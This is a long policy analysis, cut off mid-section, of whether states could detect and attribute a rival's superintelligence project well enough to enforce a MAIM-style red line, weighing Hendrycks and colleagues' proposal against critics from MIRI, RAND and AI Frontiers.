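# Detecting and attributing a rival's superintelligence project: what a credible red line requires

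## What a red line against superintelligence has to detect

A red line is a limit that a state declares in advance, warning that it will answer any crossing with force, sabotage or another severe penalty. Governments have drawn such lines around invasions, missile deployments and nuclear weapons programmes. In recent years some strategists and campaigners have proposed one for superintelligence, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, define as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". They expect that a state with sole possession of such a system would outpace its rivals in weapons and economic output, and that a careless project that lost control of its system would endanger every state. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the great powers would deter one another by threatening to sabotage superintelligence projects.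 Below, a superintelligence bid is a project that aims to build such AI and so to dominate rivals. The declaring state is the one that draws the line and must watch for crossings.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means something weaker than superintelligence. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the common definition of AGI as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. In September 2026, however, the White House said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to use "super intelligence" as the name for AI in general, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries, which Berkowitz reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026),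 therefore covers AI in general and does not limit superintelligence in the strict sense.

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have declared a red line against a superintelligence bid. The closest thing to a shared limit is an understanding that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump and Xi reached it at their November meeting in Shenzhen, but that both governments left it out of their written statements. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology.

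Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, calls for a ban, as does Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress. Stokes considers what Washington might do if China were about to reach AGI first, up to bombing datacentres. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, he also wants US agencies to begin working out what intelligence they would need before taking such steps. A state would have to settle what intelligence it needs even if it had no doubt that the steps were wise.

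### Why the other side must expect to be seen

Deterrence makes an action less attractive to a rival by threatening a penalty for it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Three concern the red line itself: the rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing it, the declaring state can monitor it, and the declaring state can communicate it clearly. The other four concern the threat and the rival: the rival believes the declaring state is able to carry out the threat, the rival believes the state is willing to do so, the penalty outweighs what the rival stands to gain, and the rival responds to penalties and benefits at all.

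Monitoring affects a rival's calculation as much as the declaring state's. Even a severe threatened punishment carries little weight with a government that expects to cross the red line unseen. Deterrence therefore depends on whether the rival believes it would be detected. Excellent secret sources that nobody suspects may well reveal a bid for superintelligence, but they will not have discouraged it.

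MIRI illustrates the general scheme with Taiwan. The United States keeps its commitments there deliberately vague, but the implicit line is the start of a large-scale Chinese attack. Everyone would know if an invasion fleet had sailed and who had sent it. A bid for superintelligence has no comparably clear moment, because most of what goes into one also goes into the ordinary business of building and selling AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge this difficulty in a table of problems in AI policy. They class surveilling rival AI projects as a "wicked" problem, one that is open-ended and demands constant adaptation, whereas they class preparing cyberattacks on datacentres as "tame" because it has well-defined boundaries and criteria for success.

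### What there is to observe

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Making one begins with compute, the computing power that developers use to build and run AI. CNAS (2025) describes the current route to new capabilities as amassing specialised chips in massive datacentres, where developers train, enhance and deploy their models. Analysts measure compute in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. Because chips differ in performance, analysts often convert a stock of them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single H100, a datacentre chip Nvidia introduced in 2022.

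Once the chips are in place, with enough electricity and cooling to run them, the developer starts a training run. The chips process an enormous quantity of data, often for weeks or months, and adjust the numbers inside the model until it performs well. Developers then train the model further on particular skills and add software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. MIRI points out that a model's abilities can rise considerably at this stage, in ways its developers do not entirely foresee. Using the model is called inference, and it can run on the same chips, in the same building, as the training did.

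Some of these stages leave much more evidence than others. Construction, power lines and cooling plant are out in the open, where a state can detect them by what arms controllers call national technical means, its own satellites, sensors and signals interception, used without the other side's consent. Chip purchases leave orders, shipments and customs records. A new method for training models may leave no trace outside a company's internal servers and its employees' memories, so an outsider would need a spy, an intercepted message or a careless publication to learn of it.

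A rival can also reduce the traces its project leaves. It can hold covert compute, meaning chips or whole datacentres hidden from other states or inspectors. It can use distributed training, in which several sites train one model and exchange updates over ordinary networks, so that no single site looks large enough to worry about. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method, may also let it reach the same capability with less hardware than before. How well any of this would work in practice is disputed.

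### Five questions

Suppose analysts in a state that has declared a red line notice a new complex in satellite images, beside a power station in the rival's interior. They have to answer five questions before their government can act.

1. Does a facility exist, and are there others like it?
2. What is it doing?
3. How close is the project to the forbidden point?
4. Whose is it?
5. Is there time to act?

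The complex in the photograph clearly exists. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, counts establishing this as the easier part of monitoring, since datacentres and their power sources are visible physical infrastructure. It is harder to show that there are no other sites. Finding nine sites does not rule out a tenth, and a government that means to break a declared limit has every reason to put the important work at a site that analysts have not found.

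It is harder to tell from above what the complex is doing. It might serve a chatbot to millions of customers, train a weather forecasting model, or train the rival's most advanced system, and it might do all three within a month. Partly for this reason, Stokes considers AI harder to monitor than a nuclear programme in many respects. *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (Il Quotidiano del Sud, 2026) summarises his view that chips, datacentres, energy, software and skilled staff are all civilian or dual-use, and that finding them does not automatically prove a secret programme exists.

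How close a rival is to crossing a red line depends on where the declaring state has drawn it. Hendrycks, whom MIRI quotes, gives the example of "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". He and his co-authors call this intelligence recursion, a process in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. To know that a rival was about to start this process, analysts would need to know how good its best unreleased model was at research, which overhead photographs cannot show. A line drawn at some number of chips would be much easier for them to monitor, but it would also catch a good deal of harmless work.

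It may be harder to establish who owns a project than who owns a building, which is often simple. Chinese entities can rent computing power in datacentres outside China, and the US Commerce Department moved on 16 November 2026 to restrict that access, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. So a project may belong to a different country from the one where its chips are located. A company's ambition is also not necessarily its government's. Stokes finds that China does not currently pursue AGI as a formally defined national goal, although some Chinese companies and institutions name it as a long-term prospect and the current Five-Year Plan mentions exploring paths towards it. All the major American laboratories state AGI or superintelligence as their aim, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has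 an Observability Problem* (2025). If an announced aim were enough to count as a bid, Beijing could say that several bids were already under way in the United States.

The last question is whether there is enough time to act. Warning time is the interval between the first reliable sign of a bid and the moment when it is too late to stop it. In that interval, the declaring state has to confirm the sign, persuade its own leaders, perhaps warn the rival, and then carry out whatever it threatened. A slow answer to any of the other questions can therefore be as bad as a wrong one. If the analysts in the example needed eight months to understand the complex, and the project needed six more months to finish, they would have an accurate account too late to stop the project.

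### Detection, attribution and verification

Detection is learning that a forbidden activity is taking place. Attribution is establishing who runs the activity, whether a government backs it, and what it is for. Verification is checking compliance with agreed rules, usually with some access that the inspected state has granted.

Detection can fall well short of verification, as it did during the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963. A seismic station could pick up a tremor from a distant underground explosion, but seismologists could not always tell such a test from an earthquake. The negotiators therefore discussed verification by inspectors who would visit suspicious sites. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. The two sides never agreed on a comprehensive ban, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, the category that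 most needed inspectors.

Attribution was hardly an issue in those talks, because a test on a state's own territory showed who had conducted it. It would matter a great deal for a cluster of chips rented in a third country. An intelligence service might have to trace the lease to a trading company and the trading company to an AI developer, then find out whether a ministry was directing the developer's work or merely buying its products.

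Of the five questions, detection covers existence, activity and closeness, and attribution covers ownership and purpose. Verification can improve the answers to any of them, with the rival's help. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set size. Laboratories and cloud providers would keep tamper-evident records of chip use, and a joint body would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access where something looked wrong. Daley acknowledges that this depends on both sides wanting to avoid surprise more than they want to achieve it. A state that expected a lasting monopoly from being first would have no reason to take part, and its rivals would again have to rely on satellites and spies.

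### False alarms and missed bids

A state that declares a red line can raise a false alarm or miss a real bid for superintelligence. AI Frontiers gives a hypothetical example of each. In the first, US intelligence sees China stockpiling high-end chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Washington activates its sabotage plans, and China may retaliate. In the second, US agencies fail to notice that Chinese developers are using a powerful new model architecture. China's chips and buildings have not changed enough to alarm anyone, so the United States does not respond, and China reaches superintelligence first.

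With the same evidence, a government can usually reduce false alarms only by missing more real bids for superintelligence, and vice versa. If it treats every large chip purchase as a bid, it will miss few bids but attack some cloud services, and a rival that expects to be attacked for its cloud services has little reason to hold back. If it waits for proof, it will avoid those attacks but may act too late. According to AI Frontiers, fear will push governments to act early, because a missed bid could cost a state its independence and each side knows the other is reasoning the same way and may strike first. Only better evidence lowers both risks. Without it, how much doubt to accept is a political choice, as it was in the 1963 test-ban talks, when, Daley notes, no technical expert had supplied either of the proposed numbers of inspections, three or seven.

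A government could clear up some false alarms by asking its rival, provided the answer was believable and came quickly. In September 2026, US and Chinese officials discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, to keep misunderstandings from growing into security crises. By mid-November it was not yet operational, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), and the two governments were still relying largely on direct contact between senior officials.

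## The view that rival projects are visible enough

Satellites, hackers and agents give the United States and China ways to watch each other's AI industries without the other's cooperation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think these are enough to catch a bid for superintelligence before it succeeds. They describe MAIM as the situation the AI superpowers are already in, so governments mainly need to acknowledge it and keep it stable. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US organisation, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared in March 2025. That September, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to several of the paper's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

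MAIM depends more on good observation than mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine it is named after. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which is obvious without espionage. Hendrycks and Khoja class MAIM as pre-emption, in which rivals disrupt a project once they perceive it as an imminent threat. The disrupting state therefore acts on its own reading of the evidence, before the harm it fears has occurred.

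### Buildings that are hard to hide

A strategy proposed in 2024 called for the United States to race to superintelligence through a government effort modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in secret. One objection from Hendrycks and colleagues is that satellites would easily observe such a project in the desert. Hendrycks expanded on this in a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He said that a trillion-dollar datacentre would be visible from orbit and that people would notice if several hundred leading researchers suddenly went missing. Noticing the missing researchers would not require satellites, because few people can do this work at the highest level and their colleagues know who they are.

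His interviewer, Kevin Frazier, half-jokingly suggested hollowing out a mountain. The paper estimates that an underground datacentre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars, and it expects cooling to be difficult. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which a large site has to release somewhere, however deep the chips are. A state that accepted the delay would also risk falling behind a competitor that built in the open.

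Hendrycks and Khoja discuss burying a datacentre mainly as a way to protect it from bombing. Burial also affects concealment, because if the excavation took years, rivals would have that long to notice it.

Developers have increased the compute behind AI models exponentially for decades, and Hendrycks and colleagues treat compute as a way of tracking capability. If they are right, a state that knows how many advanced chips its rival has, and where, has a rough idea of the most powerful model the rival could build. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect satellite imagery to reveal undeclared datacentres easily.

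### Laboratories that leak

Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on espionage to learn what the people inside a datacentre are doing, and they think the companies are poorly defended against it. An exploit for the iPhone or for Slack, the messaging service many companies use internally, would be enough to spy on most of these companies. In the interview, Hendrycks said that a single undisclosed flaw in Slack would expose xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He was illustrating how easy the spying would be, and did not claim that anyone had done it.

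Beijing could also get information through the companies' staff. Hendrycks said that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the top researchers at these companies, and that Beijing could pressure them through relatives in China. He added that he was not calling them spies. He gave no source for the percentage.

An intelligence service that reads a company's internal messages could learn much that it cannot learn from the company's chips, including what a training run is for, how the unreleased model performs, and whether managers plan to hand research over to it. Companies could try to improve their security, but Hendrycks doubts they can do so in time. Making a laboratory secure against a superpower might mean dismissing foreign researchers and requiring security clearances for the rest, which he thinks would take years and make the company lose its competitive position.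 He also does not want companies to try very hard, because he thinks a rival that can read its opponent's plans can satisfy itself that no bid for superintelligence is imminent, which it could not do under perfect secrecy.

Most of this evidence concerns American companies. Hendrycks called the United States "basically an open book" and doubted that China needed to expand its spying, but urged Washington to improve its ability to spy on programmes abroad. His examples are therefore much stronger evidence that Beijing could see an American bid than that Washington could see a Chinese one.

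Hendrycks also worried that Washington might not know enough about its own companies. He imagined a White House Situation Room meeting at which the CIA reports a large new Chinese project. Somebody asks how far along the American companies are, and nobody can say, because the government has stopped requiring them to report. The president therefore cannot judge whether the Chinese project is about to overtake them. Hendrycks thought China probably knew more about those companies than the US government did.

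Some critics doubt that governments would have the foresight to respond to a rival racing to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spying on a rival's technology is an intelligence agency's job even when little is at stake, and that people there "do not need much excuse" to look at AI. They assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to AI's importance as American ones. On this account, agencies would be collecting evidence well before leaders decided that it mattered, and even leaders with no particular view about superintelligence may receive it.

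### The line they would draw

Hendrycks and colleagues do not want to use AGI as the red line because people define it in different ways and AI systems acquire abilities unevenly. Hendrycks told Frazier that he would not be surprised if AI systems were publishing mathematics papers before a robot could fold his laundry. Two governments could disagree about whether the same system was AGI, and Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat tied to such an empty term would not shape a rival's expectations.

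They propose the intelligence recursion instead. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that this goes beyond current practice, in which AI systems assist human researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a developer that makes 10,000 copies of an AI system able to do AI research at an expert level. If the copies together sped research up tenfold, the developer would get through a decade of progress in a year. Hendrycks used larger numbers in the interview, saying that OpenAI then had perhaps 200 researchers and might one day run 100,000 AI researchers of world-class ability, each working at a hundred times human speed.

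These figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured a recursion, but they explain why the proposal puts the limit at this point. The critics Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either superpower could gain a decisive advantage, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of that size into one that no rival could close, and add that most frontier AI companies are planning for one. A recursion would also alarm a country's allies, since the developer might lose control of the result. A state that opposed one could therefore hope for support it would not get for attacking an ordinary commercial project.

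The argument is that outsiders could see a rival's superintelligence project begin, because it would need a great many chips, in datacentres that satellites can find, and would take place inside companies with weak security. Analysts would have to combine satellite evidence with evidence from inside the company, because ten thousand AI agents doing research might run on similar machines to ten thousand doing customer service. To tell them apart, analysts would need internal documents or messages showing how much of the research people still did.

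A recursion would also have to last long enough for rivals to respond. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's analysis of MAIM, argues that it could be over in days or weeks, which would make the limit irrelevant. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they consider ample time to respond. Hendrycks gave Frazier the example of a year. The evidence on speed is disputed. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if a recursion proves too close to superintelligence to serve as the limit, states could use the monitoring arrangements already in place to enforce an earlier one, with a wider margin of safety.

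### Answers to the critics

Hendrycks and Khoja answer several critiques, including Jason Ross Arnold's AI Frontiers article, which gives examples of a false alarm and a missed bid. Another came from Iskander Rehman of RAND, a US research organisation, and his colleagues, who warned that a state with poor intelligence about its rival's progress might resort to sabotage too early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence and sudden advances make conflict more likely. They deny that these dangers are peculiar to MAIM, because any race to superintelligence would leave frightened governments watching each other's projects, and some might go further than sabotaging a datacentre. They suggest that a nuclear power with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

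This is a reasonable argument for preferring MAIM to a disorganised race. It gives less support to the claim that rival projects are visible, because it would apply equally well if they were not. In that case, poor visibility would be a problem for everyone, and a declared limit would still be hard to enforce.

Critics also complain that MAIM lacks exact limits, and the original proposal was loose in places. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed in TIME, says Washington must make clear that any "rival destabilizing AI project", especially one aiming at superintelligence, will provoke retaliation. That wording covers much more than a recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can work without exact thresholds if governments keep talking about how they would respond to particular developments. A looser limit would also make analysts' work easier, because they would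 only have to prove that a project was plainly heading for a point their government had said it would not accept, not that it had passed a precise one.

If talking fails, a government can make its meaning clear by acting early and mildly. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to understand in advance an escalation ladder of increasingly severe steps: espionage, covert interference with training runs, cyberattacks, and possibly the bombing of datacentres. A developer whose training run kept failing without an innocent explanation would learn that somebody was watching and objected. Hendrycks and Khoja say that, in the worst case, early escalations would serve as the message that a rival has crossed a line. They also think the risk of sabotage can deter even if the victim can't prove who was responsible.

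Starting low on the escalation ladder would also limit the damage from a false alarm, because wrongly sabotaging a training run would cost the rival a lot of money but do less harm than bombing a data center that turned out to run a cloud service.

The rival's reaction would then itself be evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if the rival moved its project behind heavy defences, refused to discuss it and ignored several rounds of mild sabotage, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. An innocent government might also fortify its datacentres after an attack, though Hendrycks and Khoja would expect it to be more willing to explain itself.

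### How the threat is supposed to open the datacentres

Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the threat of sabotage, rather than goodwill, to get states to accept inspections. Verification is intrusive, and a government that feels safe has little reason to let foreigners examine its most valuable technology. A government that knows a rival may wreck a datacentre on suspicion gains by removing the suspicion, and letting inspectors in may be less of a burden than fortifying the site. The rival can also use the threat to demand access. Critics reply that states would need much of the openness inspections provide before the threat could work.

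Hendrycks and colleagues point to the Open Skies Treaty, a 1992 agreement that let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Hendrycks says the members gave up some secrecy because mutual inspection made them all safer. For AI, the paper suggests inspections done partly by AI systems, which might one day report that a datacentre was following the rules without revealing its owner's code. Another measure, location verification, would confirm that chips are where their owner says they are. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the research on carrying out these measures as early but promising.

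Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as changing over time. It would begin without a new treaty, with each side relying on its own spies and saboteurs. They hope this would delay superintelligence for some years while governments built an arrangement they could verify. Each side would then have the means to enforce later agreements. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt in development, for instance, unless each could detect a violation and stop it.

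### What has to be true

MIRI begins its analysis with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for states to be willing to bomb rogue datacentres. That proposal assumes that states can monitor AI progress and interrupt it at some point before anyone builds smarter-than-human systems. MAIM depends on a similar assumption, which consists of several factual claims.

- Superintelligence will continue to require so much compute that the chips fill a small number of very large sites, even as methods improve.
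- No state can bury, disguise or scatter those sites without losing so much time and money that it falls out of the race.
- Foreign intelligence services can get inside the leading AI projects and stay there, in China as well as in the United States.
- What they find there is enough to tell an autonomous recursion from ordinary research with AI assistance.
- The route to superintelligence runs through a recursion, and the recursion has a beginning that outsiders can recognise.
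- The recursion lasts for months or years, which is longer than a government needs to confirm the evidence, make a decision and carry out the sabotage.
- Outsiders can tell whether a company's recursion is also its government's bid, or can afford to treat it as one regardless.
- A government that suffers mild sabotage, or expects worse, will understand the reason and prefer inspection to deeper concealment.

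## The view that a bid cannot be seen in time

Critics of MAIM dispute several of these claims, especially those about observation. They think a government relying on satellites and spies would be prone to miss bids and raise false alarms. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Writing for MIRI in April 2025, David Abecassis tested it against the conditions for deterrence, and Jason Ross Arnold wrote about its "observability problem" for AI Frontiers that August. Wildeford and Delaney compared it with nuclear deterrence point by point in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

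MIRI's technical governance team adds in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that observation and sabotage would both have to consistently outpace a rival's progress toward a decisive advantage. A single successful bid could end the arrangement.

### Arnold's four problems

Arnold's first objection is that governments would be watching the wrong things. He thinks compute, chips and datacentres, which he calls the "big three" observables, are unreliable measures of progress because a developer could also advance through new algorithms, new architectures or more efficient ways of learning from data. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised Washington in roughly this way in January 2025. Wildeford and Delaney add that foreign analysts, unlike radar operators who see a missile coming, might be unable to judge how dangerous a rival's system was even if the rival worked entirely in the open.

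Hendrycks and colleagues propose relying on spies inside the laboratories as well as on hardware. Spying is a reasonable answer when a company's staff have described a new method in messages that a foreign service can read. It helps little when the service has no such access, or when the staff have not yet understood what their method can do.

Progress may also come in spurts. Arnold thinks a laboratory could make a breakthrough and deploy it, or lose control of it, before its rivals clearly understood what had happened. He mentions the "fast takeoff" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014, which would take minutes, hours or days. No intelligence service could collect evidence, check it and brief a president in that time.

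Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months to years. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney writes that a large algorithmic breakthrough could catch China unawares, though such a breakthrough would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress. He also notes that very slow progress might never give the leading country a decisive advantage, so a rival would have less to fear from it. If a recursion took months or years, China would probably have time to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply therefore answers Arnold only if the projections are right, and nobody has yet observed a full recursion to check them against.

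Arnold's third problem is the number of places to watch. He counted at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some with many worksites, and several more in allied European countries. Like Hendrycks, he thinks China has the easier task. Chinese companies publish many of their models, which helps American analysts, but the analysts see only what the companies are willing to release. Infiltrating the companies is harder because they have close ties to a government that can require their help and faces few legal limits on surveillance at home.

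Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI-assisted verification could help in the far future, when development may be less centralised. Arnold objects that the tools do not exist and might arrive only after AI has passed the critical thresholds. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the need for very large datacentres. For now, that need limits how many buildings analysts have to find, but it does less to reduce the number of companies whose internal plans they have to understand.

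Spying can also cause a crisis itself. An agent who finds out how close a rival is to superintelligence may also find out how to build it, and the victim cannot easily tell which the agent wanted. Arnold expects each side to respond with heavy secrecy and counterespionage. He also expects disinformation. China might rationally publish false evidence that it was further behind than it was, because a government that seems to be behind is less likely to be sabotaged.

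A commenter defending MAIM on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is arguably a form of sabotage too, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. This partly answers Arnold, since a government that has caught up by theft has less reason to bomb anything. But the theft also brings a second government closer to superintelligence, so it does not address the fear that a developer will lose control of it.

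### What a line has to do

Three of the seven conditions for deterrence that Abecassis lists concern the red line. He thinks MAIM's main weakness is that it doesn't meet them.

One condition for a credible red line is that the rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing it. Abecassis objects that fully automated research is about the latest point at which a state could react. A rival might use many AI agents for ordinary software development, which everybody accepts, and then switch them to writing a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. He calls the gap between these two uses "breakout", and thinks it is so short that no foreign government could realistically watch closely enough or respond fast enough.

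If software agents could write such a weapon before they could run AI research unaided, the rival would gain its advantage without crossing the line.

The declaring state must also be able to monitor the line. It could gain some time by forbidding the abilities that make a recursion possible, before anyone uses them to start one. Abecassis sees two obstacles. AI models tend to improve at many tasks at once, so a company that trains a better programming model for its customers will probably also have a model that is better at AI research. A ban on AI research ability would then also cover the commercial product, although Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states can keep enjoying the benefits of safe AI.

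The other obstacle is that developers cannot predict what their own models will be able to do. For example, Abecassis notes that before a new model exists, its developers do not know how good it will be at finding software vulnerabilities. Testing the finished model helps, but *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that benchmarks often fail to capture important capabilities. Developers can also make a model more capable after the tests.

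A foreign intelligence service is even further removed from the work. Suppose it intercepts a message in which an engineer predicts that the next model will do the work of the whole research team. This is only the engineer's stated opinion, which may be wrong or meant to impress a manager. Abecassis thinks that having to interpret foreign developers' opinions makes monitoring even harder.

Finally, the declaring state must be able to tell its rival clearly where the line is. Gradual progress makes this hard. Abecassis, like Wildeford and Delaney, compares it to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor advances in steps too small to justify a response. Suppose AI systems do a third of a laboratory's research in one quarter and slightly more in each quarter after that. There may be no quarter in which an attack seems proportionate, even if people are doing almost none of the research by the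 end.

### Whether a vague line is enough

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat can work without an exact line, and they point to cyberwar and law as areas where vague rules restrain people. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. Similarly, Delaney writes that nobody has specified exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but that Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew its flights would go unpunished.

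These examples answer the complaint that MAIM's line is too vague to communicate, but not the complaint about monitoring, because in both cases the defender can see what has happened. Everyone notices a national blackout, and NATO can follow an aircraft on radar. The rival is unsure only about the response, whereas with superintelligence the declaring state might be unsure whether there was anything to respond to.

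Iskander Rehman, one of the RAND critics, makes this point with a nuclear case in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. After the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe there had been a test until they saw more evidence. Rehman doubts that similar physical evidence will reveal the first superintelligence, and he expects people to recognise it slowly, after much argument.

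A government could therefore collect accurate evidence and still respond too late. Hendrycks and Khoja expect analysts in both countries to understand the stakes. Delaney is less sure about the people they report to. He writes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so China might know about an American project and think it unimportant. Even good espionage shows only what a rival is doing now, and the effects of an unprecedented technology are much harder to foresee. Delaney still thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a personal estimate that rests partly on his expectation that China will become better informed.

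In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr argues that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. He agrees that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack, and doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. But he thinks no single step would give one country complete dominance, so a government that missed one could still catch up.

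Mazarr and Arnold both think MAIM would be unstable, but their reasons are hard to reconcile. If progress is sudden, a state may have no time to act. If it is slow and uneven, the state may never find the right moment, though it also loses less by waiting. A government drawing a red line now does not know which kind of progress to expect. The worst outcome for it would be years of slow change that made its threat seem empty, followed by a rapid recursion.

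### The threat that needs its own result

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular. To carry out its threat at the right moment, a state must know that its rival has crossed the line. It cannot know that without inspections, and it will get inspections only if the threat has already worked.

Abecassis sees one way around this problem. The declaring state could threaten to attack targets it can already see, either ordinary AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, unless its rival let inspectors in. He thinks that this would be unprecedented, that states would have good reason to resist such blackmail, and that anything they disclosed under it would need very careful checking. He would instead draw the red line earlier, at chip production and large datacentres, which are easier to watch.

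Hendrycks and Khoja do not directly answer the charge of circularity, but their account of how MAIM would develop is a partial reply. In that account, mild sabotage would come before inspections and would not require proof.

This makes the circle easier to escape, but a state that acts on suspicion will sometimes sabotage projects that were never bids, and every mistake gives the rival a reason to hide the next project better. MIRI's governance team, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, thinks that states might need a great deal of cooperation to get enough visibility. In that case, governments would have to negotiate much of the monitoring that the threat was supposed to secure.

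### Fear on both sides

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr worried about how governments would behave while unsure. In a passage Mazarr quotes in his later essay, they predicted that each side would watch the other's AI work with near-paranoia, which could lead to "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Arnold describes how that might happen. Suppose American leaders see signs that a Chinese laboratory is close to a breakthrough. They may prefer to attack even on weak evidence, because they fear a missed bid more than a false alarm. Chinese leaders know they might be attacked by mistake, so they have a reason to attack first even if they are not making a bid. American leaders can work that out too, which gives them another reason to hurry. By this stage, neither government can reassure the other simply by showing it what is in the laboratory.

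The argument only partly resembles the logic of a nuclear first strike. A country that strikes first with nuclear weapons hopes to destroy the missiles that would otherwise hit it, but sabotaging a rival's AI project does not generally stop the rival from sabotaging yours, as the reader who defended MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article pointed out. China would still have its hackers and missiles after losing a datacentre. The advantage of attacking first would therefore be smaller than Arnold's account implies, unless the attack also damaged the other side's ability to retaliate.

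Poor visibility may give governments a stronger reason to race. Mazarr argues that the threat of sabotage rewards speed, because a country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could then prevent the attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a related result with a formal model of two players developing AGI. A player that does not know how close its rival is has less to gain by waiting, because the rival might deploy first, so it deploys early. If reliable monitoring shows that the rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, the leader can ignore the competition and put safety first. The model assumes that the leader trusts the monitoring completely, and such trust would be difficult to achieve between Washington and Beijing.

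There is also reason to think that an uncertain government would do nothing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. War would be much more likely if the rival's leading AI systems were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. If so, better visibility would reduce false alarms but also make a real intelligence explosion more dangerous to start. Proponents of MAIM would welcome this, since a rival that expects others to see its intelligence explosion and attack has a strong reason not to start one.

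Hendrycks and Khoja themselves write that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and take no cooperative measures. Of their proposed remedies, talks and graduated sabotage could begin with the evidence governments have now, but verification would have to wait until governments agreed on what inspectors were allowed to see.

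## The view that the line must be drawn around hardware

Abecassis would fix MAIM by drawing the red line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or at their concentration in the datacentres that frontier models need. MIRI acknowledges in its analysis that this would delay some of the other benefits of advanced AI, because those benefits depend on the same chips.

Abecassis and his MIRI colleagues developed the idea into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until developers could build it safely. Scher and colleagues mainly fear that nobody could control a superintelligence, whichever country built it. A government that feared only its rival's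 dominance could still use the same limits.

### Why chips are easier to watch

Frontier developers need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print them, and that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. Governments that could monitor these companies could follow new chips from the factory to the datacentre, and could halt production if tracking failed.

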